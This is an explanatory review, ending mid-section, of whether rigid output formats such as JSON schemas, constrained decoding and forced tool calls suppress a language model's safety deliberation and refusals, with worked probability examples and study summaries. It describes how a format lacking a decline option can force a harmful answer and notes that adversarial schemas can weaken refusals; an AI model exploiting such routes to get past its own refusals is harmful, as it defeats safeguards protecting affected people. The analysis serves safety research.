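# Do rigid output formats suppress a model's safety deliberation?

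## The question and its terms

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt. Other software can't easily use free-form paragraphs, so developers often tell the model to answer in a fixed format, such as a JSON object (named fields and values that a program can read), a single letter, a function call, or a block of code. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Researchers now ask whether fixed formats interfere with these refusals. One proposed reason they might is that a model normally works out in writing whether it should help, and a rigid format leaves no room for that writing.

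Suppose a manager suspects that someone on a team of four is faking sick days, pastes the four absence records into a chat window, and asks which employee is lying. The model could name someone. It could also reply that absence records can't show this, that an accusation might break employment law, and that talking to the staff would be a better start. Now suppose the same records and question reach the same model through a personnel program that accepts only an employee code of 1, 2, 3 or 4 in return. A reply of "3" is easy to store, but it can't express doubt, and none of the codes lets the model decline to guess.

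If the model declines a request in the chat window but returns a 3 to the program, the output format has changed the outcome. The format may have kept the model from deliberating. It also had no option for refusing, which is a separate problem with a different remedy.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens written so far. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃, …, given a prompt x, is P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …. Early tokens therefore strongly influence the rest of the answer. For example, an answer that begins with "Sorry" is more likely to continue as a refusal than one that begins with "Sure."

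A refusal is a response in which the model declines all or part of a request. The model generates refusals the same way it generates other text. Safety training makes declining the likely continuation for certain kinds of prompt, but not a certain one, so the model can refuse a prompt on one run and help with it on the next.

Some models refuse in nearly the same words every time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, records a stock sentence for OpenAI's GPT-4o: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Newer models vary the wording and give reasons, which makes their refusals harder to find with a simple text search. The model doesn't write every refusal itself. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous topics. When one of them blocks a request, the developer can receive an empty answer, a stop reason (the field that records why the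 output ended) of "refusal" and a category such as "cyber." A count of refusals can mix these blocks with the refusals the model writes unless the experimenter separates them.

Where a model could deliberate depends on whether it is a reasoning model. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model without reasoning has no opportunity to deliberate, because the first token it generates is already part of the reply. A reasoning model first generates a reasoning trace, a sometimes very long text that precedes the final answer. It generates both token by token, and every token of the answer depends on the trace as well as the prompt. The decision to refuse could therefore occur before the trace begins, during it, or at the transition from trace to answer.

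Outsiders often can't read the trace. Anthropic's interface, for example, returns at most a summary of it, according to *Thinking*, a page in the company's developer documentation.

Safety deliberation is the reasoning, written out before the answer, about whether and how to help. In the sick-leave case, it might cover what the records can prove, what the manager intends, and what happens to an employee the model wrongly names. Some developers train for it directly. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe deliberative alignment, in which a model first learns from examples to recall a safety policy and reason over it in the trace. In a second stage, a judge model that takes safety into account supplies the rewards. A model without a trace can do something similar in the visible reply if there is room for considerations before the verdict, but a one-digit field leaves no such room.

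### Formats from loose to tight

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), a study of models that refuse harmless questions, classed its prompts as unforced, semi-forced or forced, according to how strongly they press for an answer. A finer scale is needed to describe how developers actually prompt models.

| Format | What the developer does | How the model could still decline |
|---|---|---|
| Format request | Asks in the prompt for a given form | By ignoring the instruction and writing prose |
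| JSON mode | Switches on a setting that yields valid JSON with any fields | In a text field of its own making |
| Schema with constrained decoding | Supplies a machine-readable list of fields and permitted values, which software enforces | In a free-text field, or through a separate refusal channel |
| Forced choice | Demands one of the listed options | By picking an option that declines, if the list has one, or by disobeying |
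| Forced tool call | Sets the interface so that the reply must be a function call | In an input that takes free text, if the function has one |
| Code-only output | Asks for a program and nothing else | In a comment, or by disobeying |

A schema can appear in two rows of this table. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) distinguishes a schema in the prompt, which is only a request, from constrained decoding, which masks every token that would break the required grammar. JSON mode falls between the two. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, JSON mode produces output that a program can parse, but only the stricter feature matches the fields and values that the developer specified. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each compile the developer's schema into a grammar that limits the tokens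 available at every step.

A forced choice can rest on an instruction alone, or a developer can also enforce it with settings. Anthropic's *API usage primer for Claude* gives a harmless example. The prompt asks for the Latin for "ant" and lists Apoidea, Rhopalocera and Formicidae as lettered options. The developer writes the start of the reply, "The answer is (", and caps the output at one token, so the model can add only the letter. Claude models from version 4.6 on no longer accept a prewritten opening.

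A tool call is a message in which the model names a function, such as a web search, and supplies its inputs, so that the surrounding program can run it. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists four settings, with which the developer can let the model decide whether to call a tool, require a call to some tool, require a call to one named tool, or forbid calls. Under the two settings that require a call, the model writes no explanation first, even if the prompt asks for one.

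*Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), an Anthropic tutorial since updated for Claude Haiku 5.5, compares optional and forced tool calls using the tweet "Holy cow, I just made the most incredible meal!" When the call is optional, the model generates 159 tokens of reasoning about whether a sentiment-scoring tool is appropriate, then skips the tool and replies with a question about the meal. When the call is forced, it returns three sentiment scores and no reasoning. The tweet raises no safety concern, so the example shows only that forcing a call can remove reasoning. Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, do not accept forced calls.

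Code-only output fits the scale worst. Often only an instruction requires it, which would put it in the top row, but its rigidity comes from the task. The natural reply is a finished program, and it would be odd to write one that contains only a comment explaining why it does nothing.

A strict format doesn't have to leave a model less room to reason. OpenAI's guide includes a maths tutor schema that puts a list of worked steps before the final answer, and the model produces the fields in that order. In Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the grammar applies only to the final answer, not the reasoning trace, so a model can reason in free prose before filling in even a very strict form. A safety refusal there also takes precedence over the schema, and the response then lists "refusal" as its stop reason, which the receiving program can check. OpenAI provides a separate refusal field for the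 same purpose. "Rigid format" therefore covers at least two variables that an experiment can change independently: how strictly the system enforces the format, and how much text the model can write before it commits to an answer.

### The claim as an argument

Spelled out, the suspicion about forms has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Rigid formats reduce the reasoning that a model does before it answers.
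2. That reasoning is what produces refusals.
3. So rigid formats reduce refusals by reducing reasoning.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a paper on small language models, states the idea behind the first premise in general terms. A small model may need a scratchpad for half-finished arithmetic or intermediate decisions, and a rigid schema can force that work through field names, quotation marks and brackets chosen for the convenience of software. The paper writes the quality of an answer as Q = f(R_reason, R_format, B_decode), a function of the resources for reasoning, the resources for formatting, and the budget for generating text. Because f is unspecified, the equation predicts no particular loss, and the paper allows that a large model may spend only a small share of its capacity on the format. The case to worry about is "wrong answer, valid schema," which in safety would be a harmful answer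 that fits the schema perfectly.

The argument holds only if the format removes the same reasoning that would have led to a refusal, in the same model. Otherwise, both premises could be true in some sense and the conclusion still false. For example, a format might leave no room for the working of a sum but enough for deliberation about harm, because the sum takes many lines and the deliberation takes one. Or reasoning might produce refusals in models that write a reasoning trace, while models without one refuse at the first token and so have no deliberation for a format to suppress.

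The word "by" in the conclusion is also a claim about cause, which takes a careful experiment to test. A study that replaces prose with JSON and counts fewer refusals has found an effect of the format, but the cause could be anything that changed along with it. To test the cause, an experimenter has to vary the reasoning and the form separately, either by letting the model write a trace before it fills in the same form or by keeping the free-text answer and cutting the trace short. If the argument is right, refusals will rise in the first case and fall in the second. Few designs separate the two this cleanly. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare seven ways of posing a question, from an open query to a forced choice with explanation. As they acknowledge, the seven differ both in how firmly they demand a choice and in how much elaboration they ask for, so the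 comparison does not isolate a single cause.

### Three things "suppress" can mean

In the loosest sense, a format suppresses safety deliberation whenever a model gives a harmful request an answer it would not have given in prose. Used this loosely, the phrase covers three different events.

The model may deliberate less, and the argument depends on this reading. If it is correct, the reasoning trace should disappear, shrink or stop mentioning harm when the model has to fill in a form, where the same request in prose produced a paragraph of misgivings. Refusals should also recover once the model has space to reason before it fills in the form, provided that the form has a decline option (a value, field or separate channel through which the model can refuse).

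Or the model may deliberate as much as ever, but the result may not determine the output. For example, it may write in its trace that the records prove nothing and still answer 3. Detecting this requires reading the trace to see what happens to the concern. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which had been told to disregard certain values. Five other models judged whether the excluded concern appeared in each trace and, if it did, whether DeepSeek-R1 set it aside as a condition of the task or objected before complying. If the same method is applied to formats, a missing concern suggests lost deliberation, but only if the concern appears when the same model answers the same request in prose. A concern that the model raises and then drops suggests that it deliberated without effect.

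Another possibility is that the model would refuse, but the format gives it no way to do so. This can be tested by adding a decline option and changing nothing else. In the personnel program, that would be a fifth code for "no judgement." If the model now picks it, the model was already prepared to refuse but couldn't express it. The test also helps with an ambiguous trace, since an objection followed by a 3 could mean either that the model overrode the objection or that it had no way to report it. However, a fifth code also signals that declining is acceptable, which the original form did not, so some of the recovered refusals may be a response to that hint. Running the new code on harmless requests as well would show whether the model now declines more often in general.

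Most of this evidence is unavailable when a model writes no reasoning trace or its maker hides the trace. Researchers can still vary the output format and count refusals, and with open models they can examine the internal activations.

### Rival explanations

Four other accounts predict fewer refusals under a rigid format, and none of them requires any loss of reasoning.

- The format may have no decline option, so that a model which keeps to the form has to comply.
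- The format may create a competing pull towards a valid answer; as Chen and colleagues put it, the problem shifts from "Should I respond?" to "Which option best satisfies the question?", and Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, argue that selecting an answer letter competes with refusal inside the model.
- Safety training may have concentrated on open-ended conversation and so never covered the form.
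- The model may have refused and the scoring may have missed it.

How a study scores responses can determine what it appears to find. Epifantsev and colleagues count a multiple-choice item as refused when the model's most likely next token is anything other than A, B, C or D, and they detect refusals in free text by searching for phrases such as "I cannot." That search would miss refusals worded differently. Chen and colleagues instead measure harmful compliance, and they leave out responses that consist only of an option letter. A reply of "B" is therefore a failure to refuse under Epifantsev's multiple-choice rule but is not harmful compliance under Chen's.

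## How a required format acts on what the model can say

If the developer of the personnel program wants its answers in JSON, they can ask for JSON in the prompt. They can also use constrained decoding, in which the decoder, the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities, blocks every token that would break the format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates these two influences by when they occur. The instruction is in place before the model writes anything, whereas constrained decoding intervenes at every token.

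### The instruction and the mask

A format instruction becomes part of the prompt, so it changes every probability that the model computes. It can make an opening brace far more likely than "Sorry" as the first token, but it can't reduce the probability of "Sorry" to zero. The model can still refuse in prose, although the program receiving the reply may fail to read it.

Constrained decoding leaves the model's computation alone and restricts what the software may pick. At each step t, it replaces the model's probabilities with

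p_masked(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) = p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) × 1[yₜ is valid] ÷ Zₜ

Here p is the model's own probability, and the indicator 1[yₜ is valid] is 1 if the grammar permits the token at that point and 0 otherwise. Zₜ is the sum of the model's probabilities for all valid tokens. Dividing by Zₜ (renormalisation) makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The valid tokens keep their relative probabilities, so a token that was three times as likely as another before the mask still is afterwards.

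A mask works badly without an instruction to use the format. OpenAI warns developers that in JSON mode, a model that hasn't been told to write JSON may produce whitespace until it runs out of tokens. The mask allows this because JSON permits whitespace between its parts. As a safeguard, OpenAI's API returns an error if "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation. Lee and colleagues excluded the mask without an instruction from their experiments because it produced incoherent output.

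Providers tend to both tell the model what format to use and apply a mask that blocks tokens the format doesn't allow. When a developer supplies a schema, Anthropic automatically adds an explanation of the expected format to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Comparing Claude's refusals with and without a schema therefore changes both the prompt and the decoder. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can keep the prompt fixed and switch only the mask. Lee and colleagues did this for six models with downloadable weights, and they attribute more of the lost accuracy to the instruction than to the mask.

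### What is left of a refusal

An example with invented numbers shows how the mask affects a refusal. The manager again asks which of four employees is lying about sick days. In free text, the model's first token has a 0.80 probability of starting a refusal ("I can't"), a 0.17 probability of starting a prose answer, and a 0.03 probability of being a brace.

The developer then turns on a schema for an object with one field, "employee." The output must open with a brace, so Z₁ is 0.03, the brace gets 0.03 ÷ 0.03 = 1, and the refusal opener gets 0. Even if an instruction had already raised the model's own probability for the brace to 0.60, the mask would produce the same result at this token.

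The opening brace doesn't commit the model to an accusation, because a refusal can also start with a brace. After the brace and the field name, the model computes new probabilities for the field's value. Suppose they are as follows, treating each entry as a single token for simplicity.

| What the model could write as the value | Probability before the mask |
|---|---|
| A refusal in prose, such as "I can't" | 0.50 |
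| The word "decline" | 0.04 |
| An employee code (1, 2, 3 or 4, taken together) | 0.16 |
| Anything else | 0.30 |

What happens next depends on which values the schema accepts.

| Values the field accepts | Z | Chance of declining | Chance of naming an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or "decline" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 0.16 | 0 | 1 |

With a free text field, the mask blocks almost nothing once the model starts filling it in. The chance of declining is still lower than the original 0.80, but only because the example assumes a half-completed form makes a refusal less likely. A real model might show a larger drop or none, and the formula can't predict which.

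With the list that includes a "decline" value, the mask lowers the model's chance of declining, whether by "I can't" or by "decline," from 0.54 to 0.20. The mask blocks "I can't" and divides its probability among the valid values in proportion to what they already had, regardless of their meaning. Most of it therefore goes to the employee codes and little to "decline," even though "decline" means the same thing as "I can't." A decline option helps only to the extent that the model already gives that exact value some probability.

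Explaining in the prompt when to use "decline" can change that. The probability of "decline" before the mask might rise to 0.24, while that of "I can't" falls to 0.30. The chance of declining is then 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.16) = 0.60, three times as high with the same mask. An experimenter who adds a decline option without describing it may therefore wrongly conclude that the model had little inclination to refuse.

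If the list of allowed codes has none for declining, the chance of declining is zero, however likely a refusal would otherwise be. Renormalisation would raise the codes' combined probability to 1 even if it had been only 0.01.

### One token at a time or the whole answer

The mask checks only whether the next token is valid. It ignores how likely the model is to continue from there to a complete valid answer, and Lee and colleagues call this myopic. They contrast it with grammar-aligned decoding, a family of methods that aim for the model's own distribution over complete answers, restricted to the valid ones:

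p_whole(y | x) = p(y | x) × 1[y is a valid answer] ÷ Z

Z is now a single number, the total probability of all valid answers. A token-by-token mask divides by a different Zₜ at every step, so an answer has probability p(y | x) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × …). Those divisors depend on the path taken, and an answer gets an artificial boost at any step where the valid tokens have low total probability.

Masking invalid tokens can turn the first word of a refusal into an accusation. For example, a personnel program might label its employees I-1 to I-4 and also accept "decline." The model gives the token "I" a probability of 0.50, nearly always because it is about to write "I can't," and gives "decline" 0.04. Both are valid first tokens, so the mask raises "I" to 0.50 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.93. The next token must then be a hyphen, which the model would have written only 2% of the time without the mask. An employee's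 code follows, so the program names someone in about 93% of runs.

The odds are reversed over whole answers. The four codes together have a probability of 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01, and "decline" has 0.04, assuming the rest of each value is nearly certain. Dividing by their sum gives "decline" a probability of 0.80. The distortion can also favour refusals, for instance when the decline value shares its first token with an ordinary answer.

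Sampling exactly from the whole-answer distribution is intractable for most grammars, according to Lee and colleagues, and practical methods approximate it with repeated or weighted sampling. A short list of values is easier to handle, because a developer with access to the model's probabilities could score all five and compare them. But neither kind of decoding can produce a refusal if the schema has no valid answer that expresses one.

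### Decline options inside a schema

Providers set some of the limits on what a schema can express. OpenAI requires the outermost level to be a single object and doesn't accept a choice between two shapes there. A developer can't specify "either an answer or a refusal" at that level, but can put the choice inside a field. OpenAI also requires every field to be present, although a field can accept null (JSON's marker for "nothing here").

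OpenAI also warns that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the user's input is unrelated to it, and may invent content as a result. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence when the input doesn't fit the task. As in the sick-leave example, the format requires an answer even when there isn't a good one, though OpenAI's warning isn't about safety.

The order of the fields matters too, because the model can't use text it hasn't written yet. Anthropic puts required fields before optional ones, regardless of the developer's order. In its example, the schema lists "notes" first, but the notes come third in the output because only the name and email address are required. If a developer added an optional "concerns" field at the top of the personnel form, Claude would write its concerns after choosing an employee, too late to affect the choice. Marking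 every field as required keeps the developer's order.

A field's name can also trigger a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a JSON field called "reasoning," "thinking" or "trace" among the common triggers for refusals in the category "reasoning_extraction," which covers attempts to make a model reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead. An experimenter who adds a "reasoning" field to see whether refusals return could mistake these refusals for objections to the request itself, so they would need to check the category of each one.

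Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of listed values, so a program that searches for the decline option "Cannot judge" might miss a refusal returned as "Cannot Judge".

A careless design can lose a refusal in any of these ways. Researchers have also shown that an adversary can write a schema that weakens a model's refusals.

### Where the mask begins in a reasoning model

A reasoning model generates its output in two stages, because the mask normally applies only to the final answer. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, the model first samples a reasoning trace r from p(r | x) without the mask, then samples the answer y from p_masked(y | x, r).

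The prompt x includes the request for JSON, so the format instruction can affect the reasoning trace even when no mask is applied to it. The model could write a shorter trace, or focus on the format at the expense of the user's request. Lee and colleagues also tested a version in which the model first answers the question without seeing the format instruction, and a second call puts that answer into the required format.

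When a model writes a free trace before its answer, a format can block the expression of a refusal without blocking the deliberation behind it. Suppose the model writes a long trace about the sick days and concludes that the records prove nothing. The probability of a refusal in prose might then be 0.95, with 0.05 left for the four employee codes. If the schema accepts only those codes, the mask still raises their total probability to 1, and the program receives an employee's code even though the model deliberated fully.

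When "decline" is on the list, a trace can change the output because the model can settle on that value while it reasons. If "decline" then has a probability of 0.60 and the codes together have 0.05, the mask raises "decline" to about 0.92, compared with 0.20 in the earlier example without a trace. A comparison of models with and without traces could therefore find no difference under one schema and a large difference under another, even if the reasoning is equally good under both.

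A model that can reason doesn't always do so. Under what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, Claude decides whether to write a reasoning trace and how long to make it, and it may skip the trace for a simple request. Developers can turn off the opening trace on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 except at the two highest effort settings, but they can't turn it off on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. With thinking off, Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer has also requested JSON. That case involves no harmful request, but it shows that a format without a trace can change what a model does as well as how it words the result.

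A response from Claude includes a thinking block whenever the model has reasoned, but by default the newest models return the block without its text. A study of schemas and refusals on these models could still report how often the block appeared, even if researchers couldn't read all of the reasoning.

### How providers return refusals

The worked example assumed that the schema governs everything the model can send back. OpenAI and Anthropic both make exceptions for refusals.

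OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field because they needn't follow the developer's schema. The model therefore doesn't have to fit "I can't" into that schema, and the original 0.80 in the example need not fall to zero at the brace. But the instruction has also changed the model's probabilities, so only measurement can show how many of the refusals the model would have written in free text appear in the field. OpenAI's content filter can also stop the JSON partway through, and a different marker, "content_filter," records when this happens.

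It is less clear which refusals Anthropic's rule covers when it says that a safety refusal overrides the schema. The refusals that override it carry the stop reason "refusal," which Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* attributes to safety classifiers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes classifier blocks from refusals that the model writes itself, which come back as standard text.

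Under a schema, standard text would ordinarily have to fit the grammar. Anthropic's rule could be read as exempting any safety refusal, including one that Claude writes. It could also be read as exempting only a classifier's block, in which case a refusal in Claude's own words would still have to fit the grammar, as in the example.

The two readings affect the argument about deliberation differently. A classifier is a separate program, so a format can't disable it by shortening the model's reasoning. If only classifier blocks escape the schema, the system might refuse the most dangerous requests as often as before but stop refusing milder ones, which depend on the model's own judgement. An experimenter could test this with a question like the sick-leave one, which a classifier is unlikely to block but the model often declines in prose. If the model declines under a four-code schema with the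 stop reason "refusal," the generous reading is right.

Refusals by Anthropic's models can also be miscounted. A model can refuse before producing any output or partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output, which under a schema might be half a JSON object. Anthropic's servers treat a refusal as a successful response, and batch jobs list the refused request as "succeeded," so a program that monitors only errors would miss it. If the developer has turned on automatic fallback, a different Claude model may answer the refused request, and the final record can show an answer that the original model declined to give.

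### Forced tool calls and the trace

Anthropic forces a tool call by prefilling the reply. Its software writes the start of the call, and the model continues from there. This prevents the model from opening with a refusal, just as a mask that permits only one token would. It affects deliberation more than a JSON schema does, because the reply starts directly with the call and contains no reasoning trace.

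Anthropic's rules differ by model and type of thinking. In its older "extended" mode, the developer sets a token budget for the reasoning trace, while in adaptive mode the model determines how long the trace is.

| Request to Claude | Result |
|---|---|
| JSON schema, thinking on | Claude can write a trace, then fills in the schema |
| Optional tool call, thinking on | Claude can write a trace, then calls a tool or replies in text |
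| Forced tool call, extended thinking | The interface returns an error |
| Forced tool call, adaptive thinking, on models that accept it (such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5) | The call comes first, with no trace |
| Forced tool call on Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 | The interface returns an error, whatever the thinking setting |

So no Claude model writes a trace before a forced call, because either the interface rejects the request or the model skips the reasoning. Anthropic lists the outright ban on forced calls among the changes from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1. It doesn't present the ban as a safety measure, so the ban isn't evidence that forced calls had weakened refusals. For models that still accept forced calls, Anthropic says its tests showed that the missing explanation "should not reduce performance," but it gives no figures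 for refusals.

For developers who want Claude to think before calling a tool, Anthropic recommends making the call optional and saying in the prompt when to use the tool. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, and Claude notes in its trace that it has a weather function, then calls it.

An optional tool call can still have a strict schema, which restricts the inputs if the model makes the call. In the personnel program, a tool for recording a suspect might accept only the codes 1 to 4, with no code for declining. Claude could still reason about the absence records, choose not to call the tool, and tell the manager in ordinary text that the records don't show who is lying.

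## Whether required formats reduce reasoning

The argument's first premise is that rigid formats reduce the reasoning a model does before it answers. Most of the evidence comes from maths problems and logic puzzles, because researchers can count the correct answers. If a model solves fewer problems in JSON than in prose, the format has lowered its accuracy. The format may also have reduced its reasoning, but accuracy scores don't measure reasoning, and only some of the studies checked how much the models wrote.

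### The first experiments and a dispute about prompts

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with three ways of getting a structured answer from five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. They used JSON mode, told the model to write in a machine-readable format (JSON, XML or YAML), or had it answer in prose and then convert its own answer. The schemas had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so none of them ruled out reasoning.

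Scores on reasoning tasks generally fell as the format became stricter. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-8B got 75% right in free text, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49% when it also specified the fields. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 89% in all three cases. Claude 3 Haiku dropped from 87% to 23% once the prompt specified the fields, but about 60% of its JSON answers had parsing errors, which may explain much of that drop. Most models scored almost as well as in free text when they answered in prose and the answer was converted to the required format afterwards.

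On classification tasks, however, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better. In these tasks, the model chose a label from a list, such as one of 49 diseases for a patient. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helps by ruling out answers that aren't on the list.

The best evidence of lost reasoning in this study comes from a task that involved joining the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response put the answer before the reason, so the model could not use the reason it wrote to work out the answer.

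In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt rejected the study's conclusion. Kurt works at .txt, which makes structured-generation software, and so has a stake in the outcome, but the criticism was specific. One of the JSON-mode prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with a better prompt, and structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on each: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking shuffled objects.

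Kurt also found that the scoring method greatly affected measured accuracy. One set of recorded free-text answers scored 35% with a strict text search, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers, and 61% with a more flexible search. This 26-point range is wider than many of the disputed format effects.

Kurt's schema let the model write up to 250 characters of reasoning before the answer. The rerun therefore shows that a format with room for reasoning can be harmless on short problems. It doesn't contradict the finding about GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered first and reasoned afterwards.

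### The instruction or the mask

Lee and colleagues define the "format tax" as a model's accuracy in free text minus its accuracy in the required format. They measured it in ten models, using competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing tasks. The required formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. As in the 2024 study, the formats for the reasoning tasks had a place for reasoning followed by a place for the answer.

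There were 144 comparisons on the six open-weight models, one for each combination of model, reasoning task, format and mask setting (off or on). Accuracy fell significantly in 72, rose significantly in 4, and did not change significantly in the rest. Forty of the significant drops were in maths and only six in science, but the science test had just 198 questions, which makes a real drop harder to detect.

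The instruction to use a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the constrained decoding mask lowered it by another 1.6. The mask raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 56% to 92%. If these averages hold elsewhere, a developer who turns off constrained decoding but still asks for JSON would still see most of the accuracy loss.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with eleven open models. They kept the prompt and expected format fixed and changed only whether decoding was masked. The masked version matched or beat the unmasked one. They also prove that if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is valid under the format, masking can't lower the probability of that answer, because it removes only invalid ones.

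A third measurement, in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), points the other way. It also separated the request from the mask, on GSM8K problems with thinking turned off. Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while the mask lowered them by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues had also tested Qwen3-8B, on harder maths, and found that a JSON instruction alone lowered its score by about 9 points. Problem difficulty or decoding software could explain the difference. Lee and colleagues covered more models and tasks, so the instruction looks like the more common cause, but a developer would have to test a particular model to know whether the instruction or the mask affects it.

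Most of the closed models in the study by Lee and colleagues lost no points. With the instruction alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano each gained 2.5. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models avoided a loss because of special training on formats or better training in general.

GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy fell by 59 points when a mask restricted its output to XML. Its responses shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90. The model produced valid XML without solving the problem, filling the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." JSON caused no such drop, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON.

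### Why some models lose nothing

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tried to address the complaint about unequal prompts by giving GPT-4o the same template in prose, JSON, XML and YAML. They also varied the wording of the instructions to separate its effect from the format's. The format had no significant effect on the answers in 43 of 48 scenarios.

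The 48 scenarios are 24 pairings of a dataset with a format, each judged at two levels of statistical significance. The five exceptions come from only three pairings. YAML raised accuracy on last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%, JSON lowered accuracy on object tracking from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML lowered accuracy on a coding task from 83.1% to 79.1%.

Some of the differences reported as "no significant effect" were sizeable. On a test about running computer systems, accuracy went from 25% in prose to 33% in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, the study is good evidence against a large, general loss in GPT-4o. Yuan and colleagues found that format affected OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, even less, and smaller models more.

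Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, suggests that the results are mixed because a format does harm when the problem already takes up most of the model's capacity. Fan tested four models on GSM8K and found no significant effect of format in any of them, but the models diverged on 100 competition problems from the hardest level of a standard maths set.

Fan's JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long, while the ordinary prompt, which asked the model to think step by step, was 82. A longer prompt could do harm by itself, so Fan added a control that asked for the same analysis in labelled sections of ordinary prose.

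| Model | Short prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in total, about 9 from the detailed instructions and 19 from having to write the analysis as JSON. The model never ran out of tokens, and quadrupling its limit only raised the JSON score from 34% to 36%. Fan hypothesizes that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field order competes with the maths. The scores fit this hypothesis, but all four models are closed, so Fan couldn't examine their internals for evidence of it.

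Sonnet's immunity to format effects is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the test with the detailed schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the earlier batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. But a format effect would also appear only in this condition, so the explanation is hard to check.

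Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, on 133 problems from AIME, a maths competition. Its score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it answered in JSON, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. With extended thinking turned on, its JSON score was 94.7%.

### The conflict over Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that formats did not reduce Claude Haiku 4.5's performance, while Fan found that JSON lowered its score by 36 points. The two experiments differed in several ways.

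| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 500 competition problems | 100 competition problems, hardest level |
| Accuracy in free text | 91.8% | 88.7% |
| What the JSON contained | Reasoning and an answer | Many nested fields |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Change with a JSON instruction | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |

The token limit explains most of the difference. The problems themselves explain little, because Haiku did almost equally well on both sets in free text. Fan's schema made Haiku restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit, name possible pitfalls, check each step and suggest another method before giving the answer. Haiku hit the limit in 49 of 100 responses, and 45 of those were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, the same as in the other study, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84.0%, which is 4.7 points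 below free text.

The schema explains the rest of the 36-point loss. With a short schema that had only a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku scored 90.3%, against 86.0% for free text in the same batch. Fan's results therefore agree with those of Lee and colleagues under similar conditions, and the loss came mostly from a long schema and too little space to complete it.

In the personnel program, a form like that could also make the model run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict, if it has to summarise every absence record in a separate field. The program would then receive an incomplete JSON object with no decision. It would be a mistake to count that as a case in which the format made the model less cautious.

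### Counting the reasoning

A wrong answer can come from too little reasoning, but also from careless reasoning or a mistake in copying the result. Yuan and colleagues scored only the answers and left analysis of the reasoning for later work. Lee and colleagues and Fan also counted tokens, as did Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) in *CRANE*.

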